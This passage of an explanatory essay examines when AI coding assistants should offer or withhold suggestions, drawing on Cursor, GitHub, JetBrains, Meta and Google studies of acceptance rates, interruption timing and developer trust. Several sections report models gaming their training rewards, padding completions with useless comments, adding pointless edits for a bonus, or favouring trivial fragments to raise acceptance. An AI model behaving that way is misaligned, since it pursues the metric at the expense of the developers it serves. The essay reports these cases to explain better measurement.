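He also recommends doing less when the system's confidence is low. If LookOut couldn't identify a day and time, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. Coding tools could do the same. The next-edit system was much better at finding the right place than at writing the right edit, so an arrow pointing to the place would be correct far more often than a suggested edit, and quicker to check. It would save less time, since the developer would still have to make the change.

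### Training Cursor's Tab model to hold back

When a suggestion is ready, the tool can't directly check whether it is right. But it has records of which earlier suggestions developers accepted, so companies use the chance of acceptance in place of p.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) gives the clearest published example of weighing a suggestion against silence. Cursor's Tab model handles more than 400 million requests a day, and the company trains it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn higher rewards. In the post's simplified illustration, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence 0. The expected reward for showing a suggestion with acceptance chance p is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. A model that maximises reward will therefore show a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance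 is above 25 percent.

This is the rule for offering, with r/v set to one quarter. The rewards imply that the benefit of a useful suggestion is four times the burden of reading one. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on possible jumps to other parts of the code.

The training method works only with data from the current version of the model. After each update, Cursor releases the new version to users, records which suggestions they accept or reject, and uses that data to compute the next update. At the time of the post, each round took one and a half to two hours.

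The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its accept rate was 28 percent higher. Together these give about 1 percent more accepted suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so developers used about as many suggestions as before and saw far fewer they didn't want. Hiding suggestions can't increase the number accepted, so the new model must also have made better suggestions or found better places for them. The post doesn't report how long the accepted suggestions were, so they may have added more or less code than before.

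Copilot used a simpler method in 2022. According to Jackson and colleagues, a small separate model used 11 features to score each situation, such as the programming language and whether the developer had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15 percent. Jackson and colleagues don't know what the score measured, but their best guess is the chance that the developer would accept the suggestion. If so, the threshold implies that the benefit of a useful suggestion is between six and seven times the burden of reading one.

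GitHub later reported a similar pattern for Copilot's next edit suggestions. Developers had complained of too many suggestions, so in May 2025 the company released a model that was less eager to make changes. It showed 18.8 percent fewer suggestions, with a 23.2 percent higher acceptance rate, so the number of accepted suggestions barely changed. The November release showed a further 24.5 percent fewer and raised the acceptance rate by 26.5 percent, so developers probably accepted 4 or 5 percent fewer suggestions overall. They also hid suggestions less often. The reduction in interruptions looks like a good trade for a drop of that size, though GitHub did not publish how much time developers saved through fewer interruptions or lost through fewer accepted suggestions.

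### A filter in two stages

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, start from programming time. They compare how long a programmer would take to write the code unaided with how long it takes to check the suggestion and then either edit it or write the code after all. From this they derive a minimum chance of acceptance:

P* = (checking time + waiting time) / (writing time after a rejection − editing time after an acceptance)

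This is r/v again, with the wait for the suggestion added to the time spent reading it. They could not estimate the times well enough to use the formula. Their best model of checking time explained only 13 percent of the variation, hardly better than assuming the same typical time for every suggestion. Instead, they predicted only whether a suggestion would be accepted and hid those that scored too low.

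Their filter works in two stages. When the programmer pauses, a first model looks at the code and at how the programmer has responded to recent suggestions. If this model is confident enough, the filter decides without generating anything. Otherwise Copilot generates a suggestion, and a second model uses it along with the earlier information to decide whether to show it. The first stage saves computing and waiting time but is much less accurate. Given one suggestion the programmer accepted and one they rejected, it would rank them correctly about 63 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for the second stage.

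Mozannar and colleagues tested the filter on two weeks of records from 535 programmers at Microsoft who were writing Python. Copilot had shown them about 169,000 suggestions, and they had accepted roughly a fifth. At one setting, the filter would have hidden 25.3 percent of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 94.7 percent of those. It would also have avoided generating 12.9 percent of them. At a stricter setting that ignored waiting time, it would have hidden 52.9 percent, of which programmers had rejected 91.3 percent.

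The loss is larger than these figures suggest. At the stricter setting, programmers had accepted 8.7 percent of the suggestions that the filter would have hidden, and these accepted suggestions made up 4.6 percent of everything shown. Programmers had accepted only 22.5 percent of all suggestions, so the filter would have removed about a fifth of the ones they used. The paper reports that the acceptance rate would have doubled to 45.6 percent, but its formula subtracts too little for the accepted suggestions that the filter hides. The correct figure is about 38 percent.

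Even so, the stricter setting could be worthwhile. With the invented figures from earlier, hiding 52.9 of every 100 suggestions saves about 265 seconds of reading and gives up 138 seconds of help. If reading a suggestion took 2 seconds instead of 5, the filter would save only about 106 seconds, less than the help it gives up. The filter's accuracy is the same in both cases, so a company can't tell from accuracy alone whether to turn it on.

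Some of the missing information is known only to the programmer. In an earlier study, Mozannar and colleagues asked 21 programmers to label what they had been doing at each suggestion, such as thinking about the code or checking a suggestion. A model given those labels predicted acceptance correctly 84 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent without them.

### What happens when filters run live

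When a filter is tested by replaying old records, the programmers in them can't react to it. De Moor and colleagues tested filters with live users of JetBrains editors, in Java, Python and Kotlin. Acceptance rates rose by 33 to 48 percent, but the share of new code that came from completions fell by 10 to 14 percent, which suggests the filters were hiding help that developers would have used.

None of these falls was statistically significant, but the groups were small, with 62 to 151 users each, and the share fell in all three languages. The company also tested a trigger model, which decides whether to generate a completion, on about 3,500 Kotlin users who already had the filter. With so many more users, a fall of 2.4 percent in the share of completed code was significant. The acceptance rate rose by 2.7 percent.

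JetBrains had set the trigger model to block about 20 percent of completions, but the number generated per user fell by only 13.8 percent. De Moor and colleagues think that developers worked differently once some completions stopped appearing, which created new occasions for others. A filter may therefore reduce completions less in use than tests on old records suggest.

Filters also bias their own training data, because users can't accept or reject suggestions they never see. To collect unbiased data for a new filter, JetBrains has to turn the old one off for some users, who then get a worse experience.

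### Predicting acceptance from a developer's history

In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) report much higher accuracy for a more recent predictor. They analysed 66,329 interactions (66,239 in the body of the paper) from 113 developers on 12 projects at a large technology company. They trained a small neural network on the earlier 80 percent and tested it on the rest. Its predictions of whether the developer would accept a suggestion were correct 97.3 percent of the time.

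That is less impressive than it sounds, because developers accepted only about 10 percent of the suggestions in the test set, judging by the paper's other results. A filter that hid everything would have been right about 90 percent of the time. The company's existing filter was right 57.4 percent of the time, and a general language model given the same information 86.4 percent. Both did worse than hiding everything, so they are weak baselines. Better evidence that the new predictor works is that it was still right 92.2 percent of the time on a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions. Used as a filter, it would hide about 14 percent of the suggestions that developers would have accepted.

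The most useful information was the editor's version, followed by how often the developer had accepted suggestions before. Accepted suggestions tended to come from older versions. The company linked editor versions to versions of the AI model, and Jiang and colleagues suspect that the model's suggestions had become less suitable as programming libraries changed. The length of a suggestion and its similarity to the code before it made no meaningful difference.

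So the predictor can be accurate while using almost no information about the edit itself. Such a filter could hide a correct fix from a developer who had recently rejected several bad ones. It could also keep doing so after the company improved the model, until new data corrected the prediction. Jiang and colleagues did not test it on live users, so it is not yet known how often this would happen.

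### Why maximising acceptance favours short, easy suggestions

A company can raise its tool's acceptance rate by showing fewer suggestions. For example, a tool might be able to make 100 suggestions, of which developers would accept 30. If it showed only the ten most likely to be accepted and developers accepted nine, its acceptance rate would rise from 30 to 90 percent. But using the invented figures from earlier, the time it saved would fall from 400 seconds to 220.

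*Windsurf Tab v2* (2026), a post by Cognition, which makes the Windsurf code editor, raises this objection to acceptance rates. It warns of a "Captain Obvious" model that makes one suggestion an hour, so obvious that nobody would reject it. Cognition decided to keep the frequency of predictions constant and try to increase the total amount of code that the tool helps people write or delete. It reports an average of 54 percent more characters per prediction, with no change in the acceptance rate.

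The length of a suggestion creates a similar problem. Suppose a model writes a five-line function and each line has a 90 percent chance of being right, independently of the others. A developer who accepts only fully correct suggestions will accept the whole function 59 percent of the time and the first line alone 90 percent of the time. Offering only the first line gives a higher acceptance rate, but offering the whole function provides about three times as much usable code on average.

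Mozannar and colleagues tested whether a model trained on acceptance would rate fragments highest. They took correct solutions to 164 Python problems, cut each one off after every possible number of tokens (the short pieces of text language models process), and used their model to predict which version a programmer would be most likely to accept. When the code so far included at least one line of the solution, the top-rated version ended within the first fifth of the remaining text for more than 60 problems. For at least 40 problems, it was a single token. Every fragment came from a correct solution, so differences in correctness don't explain the result. The model was trained on what Copilot's users accepted, and part of the pattern may reflect the kinds of suggestion Copilot used to show.

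Acceptance rates also count undetected errors as successes. If an edit has an even chance of being right and developers catch half of the wrong ones, they will accept 75 percent of such edits. A model trained like the one in Cursor's illustration would show them all, since 75 percent is three times its threshold. In the earlier table, however, offering such an edit loses 65 seconds.

### What GitHub optimised instead

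GitHub originally trained Copilot to maximise acceptance rate. In *The road to better completions* (2025), the company says it realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, which users had also reported. It began to optimise for accepted and retained characters as well, the amount of suggested code that developers accept and then keep. The resulting model delivered 20 percent more retained characters and a 12 percent higher acceptance rate.

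Counting characters rewards longer completions. An early version of the new training favored length too heavily, and the model padded its completions with comments that didn't help anyone. GitHub added penalties for unnecessary comments and now compares new models on several measures.

Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes how the company trains the single model that now produces both completions at the cursor and edits elsewhere. It starts from the principle that a correct edit may still be unwelcome. During training, another AI model judges each response. Any edit fails if the best response is no edit. If an edit would be best, silence needs a score of only 0.5 to pass, whereas an edit needs 0.8. The team had found that models did better with real users when it was lenient towards silence in unclear cases.

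Another simple reward, a bonus for responses with several edits, failed because the model began to add pointless ones, such as trivial comments. The team dropped the bonus and let the judge decide whether extra edits were useful.

The opposite problem appeared when the team first switched completions to the new model without training it further. Accepted suggestions fell by 22 percent and retained characters by 19 percent. The team suspected that developers were accepting promising fragments and then rewriting them. It added longer examples to the training data and a second judge that rejected incomplete code, such as the first line of a function without its body. The average insertion grew from 38 to 59 characters, but several later versions still reduced retained characters in live tests.

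The final version also came with changes to the editor. It reduced dismissed suggestions by 10 percent compared with the previous pair of models, though this reduction is not significant after correcting for the 12 measures the team tested. Accepted suggestions and retained characters did not change significantly. One of the editor changes had a clearer effect. Copilot had sometimes shown a completion again as an edit after the developer ignored it. Stopping this cut dismissals by 22 percent without significantly reducing accepted suggestions, so developers lost little or nothing when Copilot stayed silent in this case.

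Retained characters are a better target than acceptance because they exclude code that developers quickly delete. But Microsoft checks only whether the code remains after 30 seconds and after five minutes, so a wrong edit that causes trouble an hour later counts as a success. Companies can use records like these to adjust the threshold between staying silent and offering a suggestion. To set the threshold for applying edits unseen, they would also need to know w, which they can't estimate from these measures because none follows an edit for long enough.

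## Choosing when to interrupt, and whom

The calculations so far counted only the time a developer spends reading an offer. A developer interrupted during a difficult task also needs time to get back into it, say 20 seconds. If reading takes 5 seconds and a correct edit saves 30, the offer is now worthwhile only if the edit has more than an 83.3 percent chance of being correct, up from 16.7 percent. A few minutes later, when the developer has finished the function, the same offer might take only the 5 seconds of reading.

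*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which programmers took considerable time to rebuild their context after an interruption, which led to errors and frustration. It also cites studies in which people minded interruptions less between subtasks, when mental workload tends to fall. In programming, these boundaries include running the program and saving a finished set of changes to the project's history (a commit).

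An assistant is proactive if it offers help that nobody asked for. Kuo (2025), in *Proactive AI in IDEs*, distinguishes this from autonomy. A coding agent that works alone for an hour is highly autonomous, but it isn't proactive if a developer told it to start. Proactive help has a poor reputation, partly because of Clippy, the Microsoft assistant that Kuo mentions as a common cautionary example of bad timing, poor grasp of context and too little user control.

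### Three moments in JetBrains Fleet

*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* reports on a five-day field study conducted in May and June 2025 in Fleet, a JetBrains code editor. Developers did their normal work while an assistant called ProAIDE looked for chances to suggest code improvements. In a pilot, seven JetBrains developers had found it intrusive when the chat panel opened by itself, so the final version showed a small cue first and opened the panel only if the developer agreed.

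Three events could trigger an offer.

| Trigger | What the assistant offered | Where the cue appeared | Offers | Share that developers opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer asks for an edit in ambiguous terms | Guidance on the request and ways to improve the code | In the editor, near the cursor | 35 | 46% |
| The developer declines an AI edit | The reasoning behind the edit, or an alternative | In the editor, near the cursor | 39 | 31% |
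| The developer makes a commit | A review of the changes | Popup in the upper-right corner | 155 | 52% |

Developers actively dismissed 62 percent of the assistant's offers of help that followed a declined edit, and one participant said the offers felt "like advertisement". Another said that after a commit they were "still in the mindset of wanting to submit good code". The researchers conclude that assistants should offer help at boundaries in the work, such as a commit.

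That is plausible, but the numbers don't isolate the effect of timing. If developers had opened the ambiguous-prompt offers at the commit rate, they would have opened only two more of the 35. The gap between commits and declined edits is larger, and would arise by chance only about 2 percent of the time if every offer were independent. But the offers came from at most 18 machines, falling to eight by the fifth day, so the habits of a few people could account for much of that gap.

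A developer who has just declined an AI edit also has a new reason to doubt the AI, regardless of timing. The kind of help differed too, since the assistant was reviewing finished work in one case and retrying a problem it had already got wrong in the other. A cleaner test would offer the same review at randomly chosen moments.

The study's other main result is that developers dealt with suggestions faster when the assistant had started the exchange, taking 45.4 seconds on average, compared with 101.4 seconds when they had started it themselves. The researchers interpret this as a sign that well-timed help is easier to absorb. But 42 percent of the developer-started sessions produced example code that the developer had to adapt, compared with 15 percent of the proactive ones, which mostly produced patches ready to apply. Developers who open a chat may well also have harder questions. Timing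 stopped when the developer pressed Accept or Copy, so the averages leave out suggestions that developers read and then rejected. The difference was statistically significant, but the test assumes matched pairs, and the researchers had made the groups equal in size by drawing sessions at random.

All the evidence on how the assistant felt to use comes from 15 survey replies. Ten of the 15 respondents said it helped them finish tasks more quickly, but only four called its suggestions reliable and seven felt comfortable accepting them. One complained that the commit review summarised their own changes and presented them as suggestions, a problem that better timing would not fix. Eight of the 18 original participants kept using the feature after the study. The respondents came from JetBrains' own research panel and already used AI tools at least weekly, so other developers might be less patient.

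### Unrequested help in Codellaborator

Pu and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment with Codellaborator, a small web-based code editor built around GPT-4. Eighteen computer science students, averaging 5.6 years of coding experience, each wrote three small Python programs, using a different version of the tool for each. They had up to 30 minutes per program.

In the prompt-only version, the AI responded to chat messages and to comments in the code. The second version sent messages on its own initiative and wrote directly into the editor. The third version did the same but gave the agent a visible cursor and a bubble showing its status, such as "Writing code...". It also let the student and the agent hold separate conversations attached to particular lines.

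| Version | Average time to interpret a response | Responses, all students | Interpretation time per task | Disruption (1–7) | Awareness of the AI's actions (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | 34.5 s | 175 | 5.6 min | 1.56 | 6.56 |
| Proactive | 19.8 s | 364 | 6.7 min | 4.61 | 4.17 |
| Proactive and visible | 18.7 s | 314 | 5.4 min | 3.78 | 5.44 |

Students took much less time to interpret each response from the proactive versions, which Pu and colleagues describe as a gain in efficiency, but they had about twice as many responses to interpret. The table shows the interpretation time per task, calculated by multiplying the average time per response by the number of responses and dividing by 18 students. This time hardly improves with the proactive versions, and in one case it gets worse. Consistent with this, the three versions did not differ significantly in how long the tasks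 took, although the students felt more productive.

They also felt significantly more disrupted by both proactive versions than by the prompt-only one. In both proactive versions, the agent could send messages and edit code unasked, so the experiment doesn't show which of these bothered people. Some comments point to the edits. One student found it chaotic not to see which part of the code the AI had changed, and another felt like they were "fighting against the AI" as it changed code during implementation.

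#### Making the agent visible

According to the paper's abstract, the visible agent and the attached conversations reduced disruption. The average disruption rating fell from 4.61 to 3.78, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.131). Awareness of the AI's actions also did not rise significantly between the two proactive versions. With 18 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement of this size, so the claim is unproven but may still be true.

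Eight students said that the visible agent helped them follow what the AI was doing. Others found it distracting or thought it took up too much of the screen. Because the third version added both the cursor and the separate conversations, even a clear improvement would not have shown whether students needed one or both.

#### Which triggers worked

Codellaborator's proactive versions responded to six events. Students' reactions to the interventions are more informative about timing than the comparison between versions. Students engaged with 53 percent of the 398 unrequested interventions, ignored or didn't notice 35 percent, and were disrupted by 12 percent, meaning they stopped to look and then dismissed or reversed what the AI had done.

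Students engaged with interventions most often after pasting or otherwise changing several lines (73 percent), writing a comment (69 percent) or running the program (67 percent). Finishing a block of code is also a boundary, but students ignored about half of the interventions there. Many of these messages only acknowledged the new code and asked whether the student needed anything else. After a run, there is output to discuss and perhaps an error to explain. An interruption is less disruptive at a boundary, but it still has to be useful to the student.

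The comment trigger also produced false alarms, because some students wrote comments as notes to themselves and were surprised when the AI treated them as instructions. Others selected code only to focus on it, and after 15 seconds the AI could offer to explain it.

The least successful idea was to step in when a student had done nothing for 30 seconds, even though the tool added 30 seconds to the wait each time a student ignored it. Pu and colleagues had hoped that inactivity would mean a student was stuck or had a low mental workload. But students said they were often thinking hard at these moments and would rather ask for help after failing to solve the problem themselves.

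The paper also concludes that proactive help is more disruptive while people are implementing something than while they are debugging. Help during debugging does seem less disruptive, since debugging made up 26 percent of all interactions but only 7 percent of the disruptions. Implementation had the most disruptions (18, or 33 percent), but this was slightly less than its 38 percent share of interactions. These comparisons are rough because the interactions include those that students started. Three students welcomed unrequested feedback after a program error, while two opposed it because they feared it would lead to more errors.

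### Waiting for a pause in typing

Inline completions work on a much shorter timescale than chat messages. A delay of about a second can determine whether a completion arrives while the developer is still typing. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) describes a VS Code extension that automatically lengthens this delay when the developer has been rejecting suggestions and shortens it when the developer has been accepting them.

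Once a minute, a language model uses the developer's recent activity and code changes to classify the work as implementing or debugging. This sets the range. The delay can be between 0.8 and 1.4 seconds for implementing and between 1.0 and 1.6 seconds for debugging, when developers type more slowly. Within the range, the target is:

delay = base × (1 − K × S)

The base is the middle of the range, and K determines how far the delay can move from it. When the developer is implementing code, the base is 1.1 seconds and K is 0.273. S depends on the share of suggestions the developer accepted in the last minute, and runs from −1 if they accepted none to 1 if they accepted all of them. S changes fastest at an acceptance rate of 15 percent, which Al Awad and colleagues take as the point where developers begin to find suggestions distracting. The target delay is about 1.17 seconds at that rate and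 about 0.93 seconds at 30 percent. The actual delay moves towards the target by at most 0.1 seconds a minute, so that developers don't notice sudden changes.

The extension counts a minute in which the developer neither accepts nor rejects anything as zero acceptance, so it becomes slower after a quiet period even though the developer hasn't rejected any suggestions.

Nine developers in an academic research setting used the extension through three successive phases of at least two weeks each.

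| Phase | Suggestions | Accepted | Rejected within 0.3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay, a suggestion after every keystroke | 5,460 | 267 (4.9%) | 453 (8.3%) |
| Fixed delay, 0.6 to 1.4 seconds depending on the day | 1,225 | 189 (15.4%) | 13 (1.1%) |
| Adaptive delay | 1,032 | 192 (18.6%) | 3 (0.3%) |

Al Awad and colleagues call very fast rejections "blind", because developers can hardly have read the suggestion. They report that blind rejections fell from 8.3 to 0.36 percent, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of all suggestions and the second is a share of rejections.

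Blind rejections explain little of the rise in acceptance, since removing all 453 from the first phase would raise its acceptance rate only from 4.9 to 5.3 percent. A more likely explanation is that a tool that responds to every keystroke makes several suggestions for each one the developer could use, and the developer types past the rest. Waiting for a pause in typing removes most of these unused suggestions. It also saves computing, since the extension generated 20.4 suggestions for each one accepted in the first phase and 5.4 in the last.

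Most of the improvement came from having a delay at all. The adaptive version added about three percentage points, which was just statistically significant (p = 0.045) if suggestions to the same nine people are treated as independent. Some of the fixed delays were shorter than any the adaptive version could choose, so waiting longer may account for part of the gain. Every developer also went through the phases in the same order, so any change in their projects or habits could have affected the result.

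The nine volunteered from a group of 25 people the researchers invited, and most had never used an AI extension in their editor. The study does not show whether they got more or less help per hour with a delay, because the phases differed in length and in how much people used the tool. Still, a fixed delay is so easy to add that this evidence is probably enough to justify trying one, though the case for the adaptive part is much weaker.

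### Authors and reviewers at Meta

In each of these studies, the person interrupted was also the one who might benefit. In code review, they can be different people. One developer, the author, submits a change, and a colleague, the reviewer, leaves comments for the author to address. Meta built a tool that turns a reviewer's comment into a patch for the author to apply. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised trials of whether these patches slowed reviews down.

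The first trial ran for five weeks in October and November 2024 and compared reviews with patches from GPT-4o against reviews without them. Both author and reviewer could see the patches. With patches, changes spent 5.5 percent longer in review (p = 0.029), and reviewers spent 6.7 percent longer looking at the changes. (The text gives 5.5 percent for both, but the results table has separate figures.) The total time from submission to the end of the review rose by 3 percent, which was not statistically significant.

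Reviews took longer when they displayed more AI patches, even when nobody accepted or rejected the patches. Reviewers said they felt compelled to check any AI patch before approving the change, even though they had written their comments for the author to address.

Meta withdrew the feature and changed what reviewers saw. Authors still got the full patch, but reviewers got it collapsed and had to open it to read it. In a second trial, from late November to December, time in review was 0.42 percent longer with the patches than without, and viewing time was 1.24 percent longer, but neither difference was statistically significant. Authors accepted patches for 10.53 percent of the comments that called for a code change, compared with 10.71 percent in the first trial, so collapsing the patches for reviewers doesn't seem to have made authors less likely to accept them.

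Maddila and colleagues conclude that the new design solved the problem. It probably did, since it removes what reviewers said was slowing them down, but the second trial is not conclusive evidence. Its p-value implies a plausible range for the true effect, from about a 4 percent decrease in time in review to a 5 percent increase. That increase would be close to the slowdown that made Meta withdraw the first version, and the difference between the two trials is not statistically significant.

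Neither trial showed that the patches made the whole process faster, although Meta built the tool to save time. The company later switched to models trained on its own code and review comments, and by February 2025 authors were applying patches for 19.75 percent of such comments. Meta saw no slowdown after these releases, but every engineer had the feature by then, so there was no control group.

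These trials are still the best evidence available on who should see a suggestion. They ran in a company with tens of thousands of engineers, assigned the patches at random and measured behaviour instead of asking for opinions. Measuring only acceptance would have missed that reviewers lost time, because code authors accepted patches at the same rate. Google has a similar tool that shows each fix to the reviewer for approval before the author sees it, so authors presumably get fewer bad patches. According to Maddila and colleagues, Google has not published how this affects review time.

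### Experts and novices

The right amount of interruption may also depend on a developer's experience. Emanuela Guglielmi and her colleagues proposed to test this in *How do Copilot Suggestions Impact Developers' Frustration and Productivity?* (2025). They compare automatic suggestions to training wheels, which a beginner needs and an expert finds a burden. A novice who is stuck on a difficult feature or an unfamiliar library may welcome a suggestion. An expert who already knows what to write has to stop and evaluate the suggestion, which may make them less productive and is frustrating if the suggestion is irrelevant or needs a lot of changes.

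These are hypotheses. Emanuela Guglielmi's Researchr profile lists the work among the registered reports at the 2025 Mining Software Repositories conference. A registered report describes a study before researchers carry it out, and no results from this one appear to have been published by early December 2026.

In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, a later experiment by Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, including Guglielmi, 69 students, researchers and professional developers did one programming task with any AI tools they liked and another with none. With AI, the median participant completed more than twice as much of the task, but the median score on technical questions about the code they had just produced fell from 100 to 87.5 percent. That matters for what developers learn from AI help, but it doesn't test Guglielmi's hypotheses, which are about suggestions that appear on their own.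 Testing those would require a comparison with the same suggestions given on request.

The evidence on novices also doesn't isolate the effect of automatic suggestions. In *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* (2025), students who worked on existing code passed an average of 6.3 automated tests with Copilot and 4.2 without it. They had both Copilot's chat and its automatic completions, so the completions could have helped, had no effect or hindered them.

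The training-wheels idea isn't obviously right either. A correct suggestion probably saves a novice more time than it saves an expert, but a novice is also likely to take longer to read suggestions and to miss more errors. When developers miss half the errors, most suggestions are no longer worth offering. An expert gains less from each suggestion but can dismiss a bad one quickly. Which group should see more suggestions depends on which of these differences matter more, and nobody seems to have measured them together.

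Years of experience may also be the wrong basis for deciding whom to interrupt. The argument for interrupting novices is that they get stuck, but experts also get stuck when they use a library for the first time. If being stuck is what matters, a tool that set its timing once, based on job title, would often interrupt at the wrong times, because a developer can move between familiar and unfamiliar code in a single afternoon.

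## What wrong suggestions do to trust

A well-timed suggestion can still be wrong, and a wrong one may change how the developer treats the next one. The effect probably depends on the kind of error. Suppose a developer is writing the condition for a shop's discount on orders over 100 dollars.

| Suggested condition | What is wrong with it | Cost to the developer | Likely effect on the next suggestion |
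|---|---|---|---|
| `customerName > 100` | It makes no sense | A glance | The developer may ignore it |
| `total >= 100` | It looks right, but gives the discount to an order of exactly 100 dollars | Careful checking, or a bug | More checking if the developer finds the bug, and no change otherwise |
| `total > 100` | Nothing, but the developer wants this check in another function | An interruption | The developer may ignore it, although the tool made no mistake |

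The last column is reasoning, because no study seems to have compared the three. Errors that look right do attract the most complaints. In the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 66 percent of respondents said they had trouble with AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45.2 percent complained that debugging AI-generated code takes more time, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026).

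A developer can lose as much time by reacting to an error as from the error itself. In the invented figures from earlier, reading a suggestion takes 5 seconds, a correct edit saves 30 and a bug wastes 300. A developer who ignores the next ten correct suggestions gives up a net 250 seconds of help. Spending an extra 5 seconds on each of the next 60 suggestions takes 300 seconds, as much as the bug did. That extra care is worthwhile only if it catches at least one more bug of this size.

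Ideally, the developer would become more careful only with similar code. Baltes and colleagues explain two terms from Lee and See that describe this. Trust has high resolution if it changes a lot when the tool's ability changes a lot, and high specificity if it depends on the particular situation. After the discount bug, a developer with highly specific trust would check every `>=` more closely but accept a rename as readily as before.

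Developers may also keep accepting suggestions after a wrong one because they haven't discovered the bug. A tool that makes subtle errors could therefore keep more trust than one that makes the same number of obvious ones. Accepting a suggestion also doesn't always mean that the developer has judged it. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), the study in which 21 programmers labelled what they had been doing, they accepted 98 percent of the suggestions they put off thinking about. Some wanted to see the code with proper highlighting, or to find out where Copilot's suggestions were leading.

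The same programmers accepted only 12 percent of suggestions while thinking about new code to write, and 7 percent while editing code they had already written. Some of the rejected suggestions were probably correct but unwanted. Jiang and colleagues likewise found that personal coding habits and a project's preferences helped distinguish accepted suggestions from rejected ones.

### Google's million suggestions

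*Identifying the Factors that Influence Trust in AI Code Completion* (Brown, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of what makes developers accept suggestions. It began with interviews of 12 developers at Google. Most of them mentioned the quality of suggestions, and one said that the more errors they saw, the less they would trust the tool. Some considered long suggestions riskier because they take longer to review. One developer had little trust in suggestions in C++, a language they did not know well enough to judge the code. Developers were also more willing to trust AI with simple tasks than with critical ones.

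The researchers then looked for these patterns in records of a million multi-line suggestions seen by 59,000 Google developers. They used acceptance as a stand-in for trust and reported the results as odds ratios. The odds of acceptance are the chance that the developer accepts divided by the chance that they don't, so a 30 percent chance means odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. An odds ratio is the number by which a factor multiplies those odds when the other factors in the analysis stay the same. An odds ratio of 1.23 would raise odds of 0.43 to 0.53, a chance of about 35 percent.

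| Factor | Odds ratio | Chance of acceptance, if otherwise 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Model quality score higher by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) | 1.23 | 35% |
| Short or long suggestion, compared with medium length | About 0.78 each | 25% |
| Developer certified in the programming language | 1.31 | 36% |
| Suggestion in a test file | 0.79 | 25% |

The 30 percent starting point is invented, but the table shows that each factor makes a modest difference. The "quality score" is the model's own estimate of how likely the developer is to accept a suggestion, not a measure of whether the code is right. The first row shows that this estimate has some value in predicting acceptance. Even when the model was extremely confident, developers accepted only about half of the suggestions. Brown and colleagues take this as a sign of personal preference, though the model may also have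 been overconfident.

Google gives the certification to developers who have shown, in a lengthy review of their code, that they know the company's style rules for a language. Certified developers may accept more suggestions because they can judge them better, as the interviews would predict. But Google trained the model on code that had passed the same style rules, so certified developers may just have liked its style. People in their first six months at the company also accepted slightly more than those who had been there for one to three years, so acceptance doesn't always rise with experience.

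Other results fit poorly with acceptance as a measure of trust. The interviews suggest that developers trust long suggestions less, which could explain why they accept fewer of them. Yet they accept short ones just as rarely, and a short suggestion is easy to check. A more likely reason is that it saves little typing. Similarly, developers may reject suggestions in test files because they already know exactly what they want to test. The priority of the work made no significant difference, although interviewees had said they would be more careful with critical tasks. (Urgent work isn't necessarily critical, as the researchers point out.)

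The closest measure of how one suggestion affects the next is the number of suggestions a developer had already seen that day. Each earlier suggestion was associated with 0.6 percent lower odds of acceptance, but a separate 0.8 percent increase for suggestions in the same file cancelled this out. After 50 suggestions in other files, the odds would be about a quarter lower. Fatigue could explain the drop, or developers may see more suggestions on days when they keep rejecting them. The analysis didn't include whether the earlier suggestions were right, so it can't show how a wrong suggestion affects later acceptance.

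### The objection to measuring trust by acceptance

Baltes and colleagues object to equating trust with acceptance. In their April 2026 review in *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering*, they note that much of the research that does so has co-authors at companies with a commercial interest in getting developers to use the tools. They find the practice too simplistic and think it could do harm, because misplaced trust in AI-generated code can create security risks and a high acceptance rate doesn't show whether trust is misplaced.

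The discount example shows how acceptance rate can mislead as a measure of trust. The rate falls when a developer rightly rejects `customerName > 100`. It also falls when they reject `total > 100` because it belongs elsewhere, though that doesn't show whether they trust the suggestions. It rises when they accept `total >= 100`, the only one of the three cases where their trust is misplaced.

Brown and colleagues reasonably defend their approach by arguing that accepting AI code makes a developer vulnerable to its mistakes, that many definitions of trust include such vulnerability, and that no survey could cover a million decisions. They also say that the aim should be appropriate trust, which doesn't necessarily mean more trust, and that a developer may accept a suggestion and delete it at once.

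Google's advice to companies was less cautious. In *Fostering developers' trust in generative artificial intelligence*, Storer, DeBellis and colleagues (2024) report that Google developers who often accepted suggestions submitted more code changes and spent less time looking for information, even after allowing for job level, time at the company and programming language. They conclude that "developers who trust gen AI more are more productive". But their evidence is about how often developers accept suggestions, not how much they trust them, and some of those who accepted more may have had work that the tool was better at.

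### What happens to code after developers accept it

Accepting a suggestion isn't a settled judgement, because developers later change or remove much of the code they accept. Sabouri, Eibl and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Dynamics in AI-Assisted Development*, surveyed 29 developers and observed ten. Developers kept only 52 percent of the original suggestions. They most often judged a suggestion's trustworthiness by whether they could understand it and whether it seemed correct. Sabouri and colleagues interpret the later changes as developers changing their minds about trust, but developers who accept code to inspect it may never have decided to trust it.

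Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026) collected a much larger dataset for *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*. They tracked completions after developers had accepted them, using a VS Code extension that saved the file whenever the developer paused for a second. The dataset contains 53,614 pairs of earlier and later versions of the code, from 1,141 developers using 20 models.

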